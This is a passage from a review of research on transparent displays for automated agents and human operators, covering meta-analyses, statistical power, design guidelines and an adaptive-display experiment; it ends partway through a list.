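The multiplier is 2.31 rather than 1.96 because ten experiments give only a rough estimate of the spread. The display might help a great deal, do nothing or do real harm. By the same calculation, there is almost one chance in five that it would worsen performance.

More experiments of the same kind would not help the designer much. If the analyst had 100 of them, with the same average and the same spread, the results would be:

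| Experiments pooled | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 to 0.69 | −0.59 to 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.31 to 0.49 | −0.40 to 1.20 |

Researchers now know the average effect quite precisely, but that hardly helps a designer predict the effect of a particular display. To narrow the range of effects a designer should expect, researchers have to find out why some displays help and others don't, and then pool only the experiments that resemble the designer's system.

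Even the prediction interval may be too optimistic. It assumes that the new system is like the ones in the experiments, which is doubtful if the experiments used students and scripted agents and the new system is for a control room. It also doesn't measure how bad the errors would be, and a small average improvement might not be worth having if the remaining errors were the dangerous ones.

Short gives average effects for Sargent and colleagues but doesn't say how much the effects varied. A designer can't tell from the averages whether an effect of −0.99 means that nearly every display helped or that some helped enormously and others did harm.

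### Ten experiments out of 46

In a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) tried to pool only comparable experiments. The search began with 660 articles on transparency in the "seeing-into" sense and 629 more from reference lists, and yielded 46 eligible experiments. To be eligible, an experiment had to be randomised, place people in an uncertain situation where they were vulnerable to the outcome, and disclose information about the automation. Thirty experiments measured task performance, 38 trust, and 12 situation awareness.

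In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi sorted the comparisons by whether the more transparent display added one, two, or more than two types of information. The published example of the analysis pooled ten studies. Rajabiyazdi calculated an effect size for each study from its design, sample size and F statistic, then combined the effect sizes with a random-effects model. Rajabiyazdi concludes that these ten studies do not show that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

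The lack of a clear average effect reflects the strength of the evidence and doesn't rule out a real benefit. Suppose ten studies had an average effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.09 to 0.89, so the analyst couldn't rule out either zero or a large benefit. Rajabiyazdi draws the broader conclusion that there is little evidence for transparency as a "generalizable principle". The wide variation in results supports this conclusion better than the lack of a clear average effect does, because even a clear average benefit wouldn't show that the principle works everywhere.

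Sorting comparisons by how many types of information they add is a sensible start, but the comparisons in each group are still not very similar. The same group would include adding reasons to a bare recommendation and adding a ninth type of information to a display that already shows eight. The first change could matter much more than the second, so the group may mix large effects with negligible ones.

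Rajabiyazdi also split the ten studies by how many tasks people had to do at once (groups of two, two and six) and by how much skill the work required (groups of one, eight and one). These are the right ways to split the studies, because a designer knows what the operator will have to do and how well trained they will be. But two of the skill groups contain only one study each, so no analysis can estimate how results vary within them.

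Rajabiyazdi acknowledges that many researchers had reported only some of their data, or had reported it in a form that a meta-analysis couldn't use, and that some studies weren't comparable with any others. At the time of the 2023 slides, Rajabiyazdi had not yet done the pooled analyses of trust, workload and awareness, or assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are more likely to be published. Rajabiyazdi's project page lists two publications, the thesis and the 2020 review of models, but no later journal article with these analyses.

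### Different experiments

The main differences between the four syntheses are easiest to see side by side:

| Synthesis | What it included | How it combined results | Main result for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, 2017 | 5 studies | Description, outcome by outcome | Reasons help, further detail may not |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022 | 17 papers | Significant results, sorted by operator's role | Promising for proposals and supervision |
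| Sargent and colleagues, 2023 | 81 studies | Averages, also split into routine work and failures | Large reduction in errors |
| Rajabiyazdi, 2023 | 46 experiments, ten of them in the published analysis | Random-effects average | No average benefit established |

One disagreement clearly arises because the reviews included different studies. Bhaskara warned that too much information could harm decisions, whereas van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate. Bhaskara's clearest example of harm came from the convoy experiments, which match none of the six advice experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, possibly because that review excluded technical reports. Their statement is accurate for the 17 papers they kept, but designers would be wrong to conclude from it that extra information never does harm.

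The same rule may have made the overall picture too favourable. Peer review filters out some poor work, but experiments with null results are more likely than others to remain in reports instead of becoming journal articles. Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed relevant research, which they accepted so that others could repeat their search.

Sargent and colleagues seem to have used the broadest definition of transparency. According to Short, an interface could provide it by explaining how a system works, showing the system's confidence in a prediction, or showing the raw data behind that prediction. This breadth makes it easier to find 81 studies, but it also means that the average covers very different displays, including some that give people information they could use to do the task without the agent.

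Selection also depends on reporting, because an analyst can pool only experiments with usable statistics. Researchers may report a significant result more fully than a nonsignificant one. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention a study that measured workload with two questionnaires but published the results of neither. If the omitted results are usually null, the published averages are too high, though nobody can say by how much without the missing data.

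### Different comparisons

The two meta-analyses probably differ more because of how they grouped studies than because of which studies they selected. Short describes the average from Sargent and colleagues as the effect of introducing transparency or increasing its level, which could include a change from a recommendation alone to a display with reasons, forecasts and calculations. Rajabiyazdi's first group contains only additions of one type of information. Smaller additions should usually have smaller effects, and the group's ten studies give a much less precise average than Sargent's 81. Both are reasons to expect a weaker result from Rajabiyazdi's group, even if the two teams had drawn on the same experiments.

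In the invented example, the average of 0.40 and spread of 0.40 could come from mixing five experiments in which showing reasons helped by 0.80 with five in which showing some further detail made no difference. Neither kind of display would have an effect of 0.40. An analyst who separated the two would find that the first reliably helps and the second doesn't, which is much more useful than a wide prediction interval for both.

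This is also the best argument for sorting experiments by the operator's role, as van de Merwe and colleagues did. But the experiments they grouped together still differ in other ways. Their supervision group contains both the drone message that told people which controls to take and the robot that explained it was avoiding a collision. If researchers sorted by role, type of information and starting display, most groups would contain a single experiment. Finer grouping could explain the disagreement, but there are too few experiments to show that it does.

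The unit of measurement may have contributed too. When everyone uses both displays, an analyst can divide the average change by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, or by the ordinary standard deviation of their scores. The Army aviators' experiment gave an effect of 0.72 by the first method. If each aviator's scores with the two displays had a correlation of 0.8, the second method would give

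0.72 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 0.46

Both numbers are correct, but an analyst who mixed them would make experiments with this design look more successful than those that gave each person one display. Which number an analyst uses could account for part of the gap between two meta-analyses.

### Different measures of success

Some of the apparent conflict disappears when trust and task performance are considered separately. An average rise of 0.81 in trust does not contradict the failure to establish a gain in performance, because higher trust is not a success in itself. A reviewer who counted it as one would get a much more favourable total than a reviewer who counted only performance.

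The reduction in errors is harder to reconcile with Rajabiyazdi's result, but "task performance" may also include response time or the number of goals reached. In Stowers and colleagues' base-defence experiment, fuller displays led to better but slower decisions. The experiment would therefore count in favour of fuller displays in a pooled analysis of errors and against them in a pooled analysis of response times.

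Even an error count combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and people reject 70% of its wrong advice with either display. Suppose a fuller display raises acceptance of its correct advice from 88% to 92%, as in the first of the 2025 Australian experiments. People's total error rate then falls by about a fifth, from 15.6% to 12.4%, although they catch no more of the agent's mistakes.

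This fits Sargent and colleagues' finding that transparency reduced errors greatly during routine work and less when the automation failed, though the fit is imperfect because there was still some reduction during failures. It also fits the pooled analysis of six Australian experiments, where the gain came from accepting correct advice. This suggests that the favourable averages and the doubts about transparency can both be right, because they may be about different mistakes.

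### Newer evidence

Two broader meta-analyses have appeared since, but neither pools comparisons of transparent displays. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, found that adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and machines as conditions change, reduced workload and moderately improved task performance. This result can't substitute for one about transparency because, as the experiment with Army aviators showed, who does the work and what the screen shows can have separate effects.

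*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 effects from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This gives some support to reviewers who treat better awareness as a useful result. But skilled people may both be more aware and perform better, so the association doesn't show that raising awareness with a display would improve performance by the same amount. Of the seven influences on awareness analyzed, task type had the strongest association with it, which is another reason to be wary of an average across tasks.

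Individual experiments also continue to find benefits from transparency. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability. If later experiments keep using the same few advice tasks, the next meta-analysis may well report a larger and more precise average benefit. The added precision would apply mainly to those tasks and would be of little help to someone designing a ship's bridge or a control room.

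## What prevents the experiments from being turned into guidelines?

A designer can use a guideline only if it states what information to show, to which operators, in what task, how much difference to expect, and where the advice stops applying. "Explain the agent's reasoning" covers only the first, and vaguely. The experiments support much fuller guidelines. One could write, from Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 results: "If undergraduates are choosing between two unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that is right 75% of the time, show them its calculations. They will accept about 91% of its correct advice instead of 86%, but they will not reject more of its wrong advice."

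That statement has everything a guideline needs, but hardly anyone is building the kind of system it describes. Designers need it to cover other operators, tasks and agents, and several features of the experiments make it hard to tell how widely it applies. Better research methods could remove some of these obstacles, but others exist because the effect of a display depends on the task.

### The same label for different displays

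A designer who reads that "level 2 transparency" helps people still doesn't know what to put on the screen. In four experiments, the middle and upper steps of transparency meant quite different things:

| Experiment | Added at level 2, or "medium" transparency | Added at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016: unmanned vehicles | Factors behind the recommended plan | What the agent was uncertain about |
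| Boyce and colleagues, 2015: squad robot | Hazard zones on the map | Forecasts of the robot's resources, with uncertainty |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, 2016: squad robot | An icon for the robot's main reason | Predicted losses of time or other resources |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015: soldiers' routes | Exact time and energy for each route | A forecast for the whole mission |

The label fits the soldier experiment least well. Its software made no recommendations, so it had no reasoning to show, yet Bhaskara groups its route figures with the other agents' reasons. Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies even among interfaces from the laboratory that developed the SAT model. They also found inconsistencies within single interfaces, where information that belonged to one level appeared at another, or at more than one.

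Sometimes people get the extra information from outside the display. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested a decision aid for avoiding collisions at sea. In the first experiment, "transparency" meant telling people before the task which attributes the aid used. People who were told this followed the aid more often and performed better. This is useful evidence about training, but someone who saw only the word "transparency" might mistake it for evidence about displays.

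The labels are probably the easiest obstacle to remove, because a careful reader can ignore them and look at the screenshots. Reviewers can also re-sort old experiments by what each display contained, if the original papers describe the displays fully.

### Kinds of information and amounts of it

Researchers have nearly always compared displays that each add information to the one before, so they can't tell whether a benefit comes from the kind of information added or from having more information overall. In the 2016 vehicle experiment by Stowers and colleagues, for example, one display showed the agent's reasons, a second added predictions, and a third added uncertainty as well.

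A factorial design separates the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount by testing the possible combinations. Three kinds of information, each present or absent, give eight displays. The cumulative experiment covers three of them. It leaves out predictions alone, uncertainty alone, reasons with uncertainty, predictions with uncertainty, and the display with none of the three, which is the kind of baseline that Skraaning and colleagues want in tests of the SAT model. Comparing the three displays that each add a single kind of information would show which kind helps most on its own.

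If the researchers also want to test two tasks and two levels of agent reliability, they need 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions. Each condition can have few participants because each person contributes to several comparisons. Suppose 224 people take part, seven in each condition. Half of them, 112 people, have a display with predictions, and the other half have one without. The researchers can compare these halves to estimate the average effect of showing predictions, then regroup the same people by whether their display shows uncertainty to estimate the average effect of showing it.

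One practical argument for cumulative designs is that designers usually start with an existing display and want to know what one addition would do. Cumulative designs also avoid combinations that make no sense, such as showing the uncertainty of a prediction without the prediction. But a cumulative experiment shows the effect of an addition only for displays that already contain the same things, and designers who are short of screen space also need to know what to leave out.

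### Too few people, and seldom the right ones

Twelve of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed tested people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Research on AI advice has the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI. Twenty used lay users or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and 45% of the 22 used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

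Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants affects results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that the AI improved crowd workers' performance less than other people's. They were not comparing displays, and the crowd workers may have had different tasks, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a benefit found with one group will appear in another.

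The samples in van de Merwe and colleagues' review ranged from 10 to 176 people. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the effect. To compare two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends planning for an effect of 0.4 unless there is good evidence for another figure, because that is about the average in psychology. This gives

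n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98 people in each group

Brysbaert's own figure is 100. Even the largest experiment in the review would fall short if it divided its 176 people between two displays. The convoy experiments had 20 people per display, which gave them less than one chance in four of detecting an effect of this size between any two displays. According to *Have I Got the Power?*, most papers at recent conferences on human-robot interaction reported no power analysis, so many researchers may not have noticed the problem.

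Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. If 20 people each use two displays, the average difference has to reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. If journals published only significant results, every published effect from experiments of this size would be at least that large, even if the true effect were 0.2.

Showing that transparency does not raise workload requires even larger samples. Many experiments found no significant rise, but that is weak evidence that workload did not rise. Brysbaert calculates that researchers need about 430 people in each of two groups, or 215 people who all use both displays, to show that any change is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

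Guidelines also need evidence of which tasks an effect applies to. Suppose predictions help by 0.4 standard deviations in one task and make no difference in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between tasks, researchers need about 196 people in each of four groups, or 784 in total. That is four times as many as they need to detect the effect in the first task alone. The factorial experiment with 224 people, though efficient for estimating the average effect of each kind of information, would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference between tasks.

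Experiments need far fewer participants when everyone uses every display. Brysbaert's figure for a simple comparison drops from two groups of 100 to a single group of 52. Researchers can also reduce the noise in each person's score by giving that person more trials. Both methods suit experiments with pilots and plant operators, so the shortage of these experts makes good experiments very difficult but not impossible.

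### Results that are hard to combine

Only nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and they used four different methods. The researchers who measured workload used seven methods, from tracking eye movements to a questionnaire about stress. A designer who is mainly worried about situation awareness can therefore use only about half of the experiments, and much of their evidence isn't directly comparable.

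Analysts can convert different measures to standard deviations, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions. For example, one display might make operators half a standard deviation faster at routine steps, and another might make them half a standard deviation better at spotting faults. The effect sizes are equal, but control room managers would probably value the second improvement much more.

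Missing statistics are a simpler problem. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, examined nine meta-analyses of experiments on people and robots. Most of the meta-analyses mentioned missing statistics, and some papers were so incomplete that the analysts had to exclude them.

Missing descriptions also make it hard to turn the experiments into guidelines. Rajabiyazdi wanted to compare transparency experiments on six features from a standard tool for judging complex interventions, but the published papers had no information on three of them: which levels of an organisation the transparency was for, how flexibly it could be implemented, and how much skill the experimenters needed to deliver it. A company deciding whether to install a new display would want to know at least the first two.

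Most of these problems are easy to fix in new experiments, and researchers who still have their old data could publish the missing figures. The experiments shouldn't all use the same measures of performance, though. A nuclear crew does a different job from someone who receives advice, so it makes sense to score the crew on the goals it reaches and the other person on the errors they catch.

### Short sessions with agents that often fail

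Researchers make their agents fail often because otherwise they would have very few failures to study. RoboLeader was wrong in six of its 18 suggestions. If it had been wrong once in a thousand, a participant would have had to consider about 6,000 suggestions to see six errors, which would take 100 hours at a minute each.

This is a fair test of whether people can use a display to catch a mistake. It provides much less evidence about whether they will keep checking after months of finding nothing wrong, which matters more for someone supervising a reliable system.

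One compromise is to give each participant a long run of good advice and a single error near the end, but each person then provides only one yes-or-no result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people who catch the error, researchers would need about 90 people for each display. They could recruit that many students but would be very unlikely to find that many licensed nuclear operators.

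The kind of failure matters as well as the rate. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have not explained automation failure well enough, which has caused confusion about which failures make suitable tests. The Recommender's errors showed up in its calculations. But if a faulty sensor gave an agent wrong data, the agent's calculations might all be correct, and displaying them could make the wrong answer look sound.

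Most of the agents in these experiments were also simple scripts. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded rule-based decision aids and agents controlled by a hidden person because they wanted evidence about generative AI. The evidence on people working with current AI therefore barely overlaps with the evidence on transparent displays. Vaccaro and colleagues did find that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation, but they treat this result as exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in several ways.

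### Lucky results and missing ones

An experiment that measures many outcomes is likely to find a "significant" effect somewhere by chance. If a display has no effect at all and researchers run five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

If an experiment runs ten independent tests at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The experiment with Army aviators had ten measures just for workload, although the researchers also tested them together, which gives some protection against false positives.

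Real effects can also produce inconsistent results when experiments are small. Brysbaert describes simulations of experiments with two factors and ten people in each of four groups. Both factors and their interaction had real, medium-sized effects. At least one effect was significant in 71% of the simulations, but all three were significant in only 4%. Laboratories studying the same displays in this way would report different effects, and reviewers would have to explain disagreements that were due to chance.

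Larger replications can show that earlier results were due to chance. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team that doubted its own robot experiment because only 42 people took part. It ran three further studies, with 140, 200 and 396 people, and all three failed to reproduce most of the original results.

Nobody has shown how far selective publication inflates the benefits reported for transparency. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, in the experiments on generative AI, the results from smaller studies were lopsided in a way that selective publication could cause. Another check found no sign of missing studies, but it was inconclusive. Journals have published many null and unfavourable results about transparency, including one in which nuclear crews missed deviations.

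### What better methods would fix

Rajabiyazdi recommends that researchers adopt a logic model, which lists the steps by which a display is meant to help its user. To benefit from a display of the Recommender's calculations, the operator would have to look at them, notice that a hazard is missing, realise that this changes the answer, and choose the other vehicle. Researchers would then measure each step as well as the final choice.

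A logic model would help with results like those from Australia, where the fuller displays did not reliably help people reject wrong advice. If people never looked at the calculations, the designer should make errors more conspicuous, but if they looked and misunderstood, the designer should simplify the display or train people to use it. A logic model can also help a designer judge whether a result applies to a new system, by checking whether the same steps are possible there.

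Preregistration addresses the problem of lucky results, but not the problem of small samples. Researchers publish their hypotheses, main measure and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder for them to present the best of ten results as the one they were looking for, and it leaves a public record of experiments that never appear in a journal.

Better reporting would supply most of the missing information. Hoffman and Zhao have written a guide to planning, analysing and reporting experiments on people and robots, for researchers without training in such work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) offers a template and a public repository for recording how researchers pay participants in experiments on AI advice. Payment can affect the results. In Loft and colleagues' experiment, people rejected more wrong advice when mistakes cost them more.

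Shared test beds would let laboratories compare displays on the same task with the same agent. Skraaning and colleagues describe an open-source simulator for maintenance decisions and a planned open database of transparency experiments. *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* points out that benchmarks have helped computer vision and machine learning advance, while research on people and robots has fallen behind. But using a single shared task would be a mistake, because researchers might learn more and more about displays that work only for that task.

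The most ambitious proposal, integrative experiment design, comes from outside this field. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that social and behavioural scientists run one experiment at a time and wrongly assume that the publishing process will fit the results together. They propose that researchers define the range of possible experiments on a question and then sample from all of it. For transparency, the experiments might vary in the kind of information, the task, the agent's reliability and the operator's expertise. Researchers could then test a theory by how well it predicts the results of combinations they have not tried, which is very close to what a designer needs. But it is much easier to sample many versions of an online task than many kinds of control room.

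None of these remedies would make a display work equally well everywhere. Better reporting might explain why Skraaning and Jamieson found benefits for component-level devices and not for a plant-wide agent, but it wouldn't remove the difference. More generally, Van de Merwe and colleagues say that the division of work between people and agents determines what the people need to know.

Users sometimes need to know very little about an autonomous system. One example from Skraaning and colleagues is electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's loss of traction and saves thousands of lives a year. They see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. A rule to reveal everything would burden drivers with information they can't use, but a rule to hide whatever seems reliable would repeat Boeing's mistake with MCAS in the 737 MAX.

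The research on generative AI suggests that results may still vary widely even after hundreds of studies. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the variation among their results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Experiments on displays could vary just as much. If so, better methods would mainly help by showing which features of a task cause the variation, so that a designer can check for those features before borrowing a result from another system.

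## What guidelines have been proposed, and how well are they supported?

Researchers and standards bodies have published many recommendations for transparent interfaces, but few are based on experiments that tested them. The most common advice is to show operators the reasons behind an agent's recommendations. The 2025 report on Army aviators seems to contradict this by advising designers to keep displays opaque by default. Most of the conflict disappears once one specifies the operator's task and what information the designer would hide.

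### Give the reason for a recommendation

In *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (2017), Lyons, Sadler and colleagues tested three versions of a NASA flight planner with 13 commercial pilots, nearly all of whom had over 10,000 flight hours. Working at a simulated ground station, the pilots had to divert and land six aircraft in each scenario, and the planner recommended a runway for each one. The basic version gave facts such as the runway's length and distance. A second version added the percentage chance of landing at the first attempt rather than having to go round and try again. A third also explained the recommendation, using relevant factors from each remaining phase of the flight.

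Pilots trusted the planner most when they saw the explanations and least when they used the basic version. Lyons and colleagues conclude that automated aids should show the main reasons for their recommendations because this helps build trust.

The researchers report only trust ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the explanations also led pilots to better decisions. For half of the aircraft, even the best available airport offered a low chance of landing on the first attempt. It would have been useful to know whether pilots treated those recommendations more cautiously when they could see the reasons.

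Pilots gave the basic version lower ratings if they had already used one of the fuller versions, so part of the difference may have come from losing information they had become used to.

The 2016 vehicle experiment by Stowers and colleagues suggests a more qualified guideline, that designers should show reasons and predictions but check how users react before adding uncertainty. The display that included uncertainty had the lowest usability ratings. Similarly, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports two studies of displays based on the SAT model in which trust rose with transparency but did not rise further with uncertainty information. Neither result is a good reason to hide uncertainty, because Mercado's students caught more of the agent's mistakes when the display showed uncertainty, and that benefit may justify a slightly less pleasant display.

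### Show how the agent processes information

Van de Merwe and colleagues draw broader advice from their 2022 review. They recommend that designers let people see into the stages of an agent's information processing and consider whether this information can be added to existing displays.

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a common division of automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A display for a ship's collision-avoidance system might show which vessels the system has detected, which of them it has classed as a risk, what turn it has chosen, and how far the turn has progressed.

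The advice about existing displays is reasonable, but the nuclear experiments that support it differed in much more than the location of the information.

The advice about stages has gained some support since the review. The 2024 experiment with ship's navigators is evidence for showing an agent's input, reasoning, decisions and planned actions, but not for organising them by stage rather than, say, by SAT level.

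### Advice from theory and professional judgement

Some recommendations come from theory and cover more than display design. Lyons recommends training and also cautions researchers about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who understand a robot deeply may see it and rely on it differently. That caution applies to most of the evidence on transparent displays.

In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues argue from a practitioner's perspective that people and agents should understand each other's capabilities and limits. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the need for sufficiently transparent AI systems as widely recognized. This agreement is a reason to take transparency seriously, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two displays.

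### The IEEE standard

The most formal guidance is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that sets out measurable, testable levels of transparency (IEEE, 2021). Its catalogue entry shows no amendments. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the thinking behind the draft, which covers systems from care robots to software that recommends loans.

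The draft rates a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level above 0 has a requirement, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably meets it.

The groups need different information. A user might ask a care robot "why did you do that?" and get a simple answer. At a higher level, the user might also ask what the robot would do if they fell. Certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system, and at higher levels may need its source code. Winfield and colleagues consider a recorder like an aircraft's "black box" essential for investigators.

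The levels come from the working group's judgement, not from experiments on operators. The group set level 1 at roughly what a well-designed system of the time would offer, and deliberately made the higher levels harder to reach. Some of them required solutions that researchers were still developing. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the range as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. A higher level therefore means that the system meets a more demanding requirement, and does not imply that its operator will perform better. (Nor do the numbers match the SAT model's, so "level 2 transparency" has yet another meaning here.)

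Rajabiyazdi, whose later analysis could not establish that transparency improves performance on average, co-wrote the paper. The two positions are compatible, because society may have good reasons to insist that investigators can find out why a robot injured someone, even if the same information wouldn't have helped its operator. A recorder can give investigators that information without adding anything to the operator's screen.

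### The Army report's advice

Vogl and colleagues recommend that adaptive automation in Army aircraft use opaque displays by default and ask aviators before taking over a task. They would keep transparent displays for training, rehearsal and quieter phases of flight, or let aviators call them up on demand. In an emergency such as an imminent collision, the automation could take over without asking, but it should show a clear justification and give the aviator a quick way to take back control. According to a notice in the report, these views are not official Army policy.

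The advice to ask first has the best support, because voluntary handover clearly improved comprehension. Support for the advice about displays is much weaker, because the printed averages conflict with the conclusions.

Some of the recommendations also go beyond what the experiment tested. Aviators had the panel for a whole session or not at all, so none could call it up on demand. The researchers didn't compare busy phases with quiet ones, so the results can't show that transparency is harmful in one and useful in the other. The researchers advise against permanently displaying the agent's confidence, but the panel they tested didn't show it.

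The report is inconsistent about how combining a transparent panel with forced handover affects workload. Its table of recommendations lists a short-term reduction in workload as a benefit, but its conclusion lists higher workload as a fault. Designers should therefore not treat the ranking of the four combinations as settled.

### How much of the conflict is real?

Lyons and colleagues recommend showing an agent's reasons, while Vogl and colleagues recommend keeping the display opaque in demanding flight, but the two teams studied different information. Lyons's pilots were choosing where to land, and the explanations were directly relevant to that choice. Vogl's Army aviators were doing four tasks at once, and the panel mainly showed how busy they were likely to be. A pilot may need to know about conditions at an airport before agreeing to land there, but can answer a radio call without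 a graph of estimated workload.

The difference in information may also explain why giving reasons raised trust among Lyons's pilots, while the panel had no significant effect on the aviators' trust. A pilot who knows why a runway is suitable has a reason to trust that recommendation, whereas an aviator who knows that their workload has crossed a threshold learns little about how well the automation will do the next task.

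The word "opaque" also makes the disagreement seem larger than it is. Even without the panel, the aviators could see from the switches which tasks were automated, so the results do not support hiding what the automation is doing.

A designer could follow most of the advice at once by marking automated activity beside each task, leaving out the workload graph, and showing the reasons for a suggestion only when the user presses a button. The button would fit the IEEE draft's emphasis on letting users ask for explanations. Nobody has tested this combination, but it is a sensible starting point for a prototype.

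There is still disagreement about mistakes the operator doesn't suspect, because an explanation on demand helps only operators who think to ask for it, and some of the students in the 2025 Australian experiments never did. Information on demand is probably fine for explaining a suggestion that surprises the operator, but it is a poor way to reveal that the agent is using a faulty sensor, because the operator may not notice anything surprising until it is too late.

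### Adapting the display to the operator

Another approach is to have software adjust how much the interface shows from moment to moment. Akash and colleagues built a system that did this in a simulated search for gunmen.

Participants searched 15 buildings per mission. Half of the buildings contained gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. The simplest display showed only the robot's finding and its recommendation. The middle display added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected. The fullest display also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

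A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. In light armour it took 3 seconds, but a participant who met gunmen lost another 20. When the robot recommended light armour, the average time for someone who followed its advice was therefore

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

A participant who saw only the recommendation would have been quickest wearing heavy armour every time, whatever the robot recommended, though participants didn't know how reliable the robot was. Someone who always knew which buildings were safe would have averaged 5 seconds. Participants therefore had a lot to gain from evidence that helped them tell when the robot was wrong.

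The researchers first collected data from 196 online workers, each of whom used all three displays, one per mission. They used these data to fit a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which a person's trust and workload are hidden, and each is either low or high. Agreeing with the robot is a sign of high trust, and responding slowly is a sign of high workload. The model also estimates how each display changes the chance that a person will move from one state to the other, given what the robot recommends and whether its previous recommendation was right.

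The adaptive system then worked in a loop:

1. The robot makes a recommendation for the next building.
2. The system takes its current estimates of the person's trust and workload, and selects the display with the best expected result over the coming buildings.
3. The person chooses armour, and the system records the choice and how long it took.
4. The system updates its estimates and moves on to the next building.

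To define the "best" result, the researchers combined two costs in seconds, the time lost through the choice of armour and the time spent deciding:

total cost = ζ × armour time + (1 − ζ) × decision time

They tried three values of ζ (zeta). At 0.50, a second of armour time counted as much as a second of decision time. At 0.91 and 0.95, it counted about 10 and 19 times as much. The system never showed the thermal images at 0.50, because they slowed people down too much. At the higher values, it showed them when a person's trust was very likely to be high, to discourage blind agreement.

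### What the adaptive experiment tested

Akash and colleagues tested the adaptive versions on two new groups of online workers. After the researchers excluded people with very slow responses, the groups had 100 and 97 people. One group used the versions with ζ at 0.50 and 0.95, plus the fullest display throughout a mission. The other used the version with ζ at 0.91, plus the middle and fullest displays.

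Participants made the best decisions, but took the longest, when they always had the fullest display. The adaptive versions fell between the simplest and fullest displays on both measures. For example, the version at 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than the middle display. The system therefore let a designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it didn't combine the accuracy of the fullest display with the speed of the simplest.

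The experiment also doesn't show that the results came from adapting to the individual. A system that switched between displays at random might also have produced results between the two extremes. A better comparison would give some participants the exact sequence of displays that the system had chosen for someone else. If they did worse than people whose displays responded to their own behaviour, the adaptation would have been useful.

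The decisions and response times were measured, but trust and workload were only computed. The researchers report no check of their estimates against questionnaires. In the fitted model, a person with high trust agrees with the robot 98% of the time, and a person with low trust agrees only 0.3% of the time. Suppose the system puts the chance of high trust at 10% and the person then agrees. The new estimate is

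(0.10 × 0.979) / (0.10 × 0.979 + 0.90 × 0.003) = 0.97

A single agreement moves the trust estimate from 10% to 97%. "Trust" in this model is therefore little more than a record of whether the person has just agreed, which is reliance rather than an attitude. The estimate would be the same for someone who studied the thermal images and correctly agreed as for someone who agreed without thinking. The workload estimate has a similar problem, since people may respond slowly just because they have seven images to look at.

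The model would also be harder to use in a real system, because it needs to know whether the previous recommendation was right. The simulation revealed this at once, but a ship's crew might not find out for hours. The researchers also fitted the model to missions in which the display stayed the same, and they acknowledge that frequent changes could affect people in ways it doesn't capture. The first of the 2025 Australian experiments raised a similar concern, because its displays alternated unpredictably.

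Vogl and colleagues also recommend adapting in real time to signs such as where an aviator is looking. But earlier in the same report, they say that turning noisy physiological signals into usable output is not technically feasible at present.

### A map of the choices

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, offer a way to organise design choices without ranking them. They classify each message from an agent in three ways:

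- **What it conveys:** the agent's current state, its reasoning, or its future plans.
- **What part of the task it concerns:** an immediate action, a short sequence of steps, or the overall goal.
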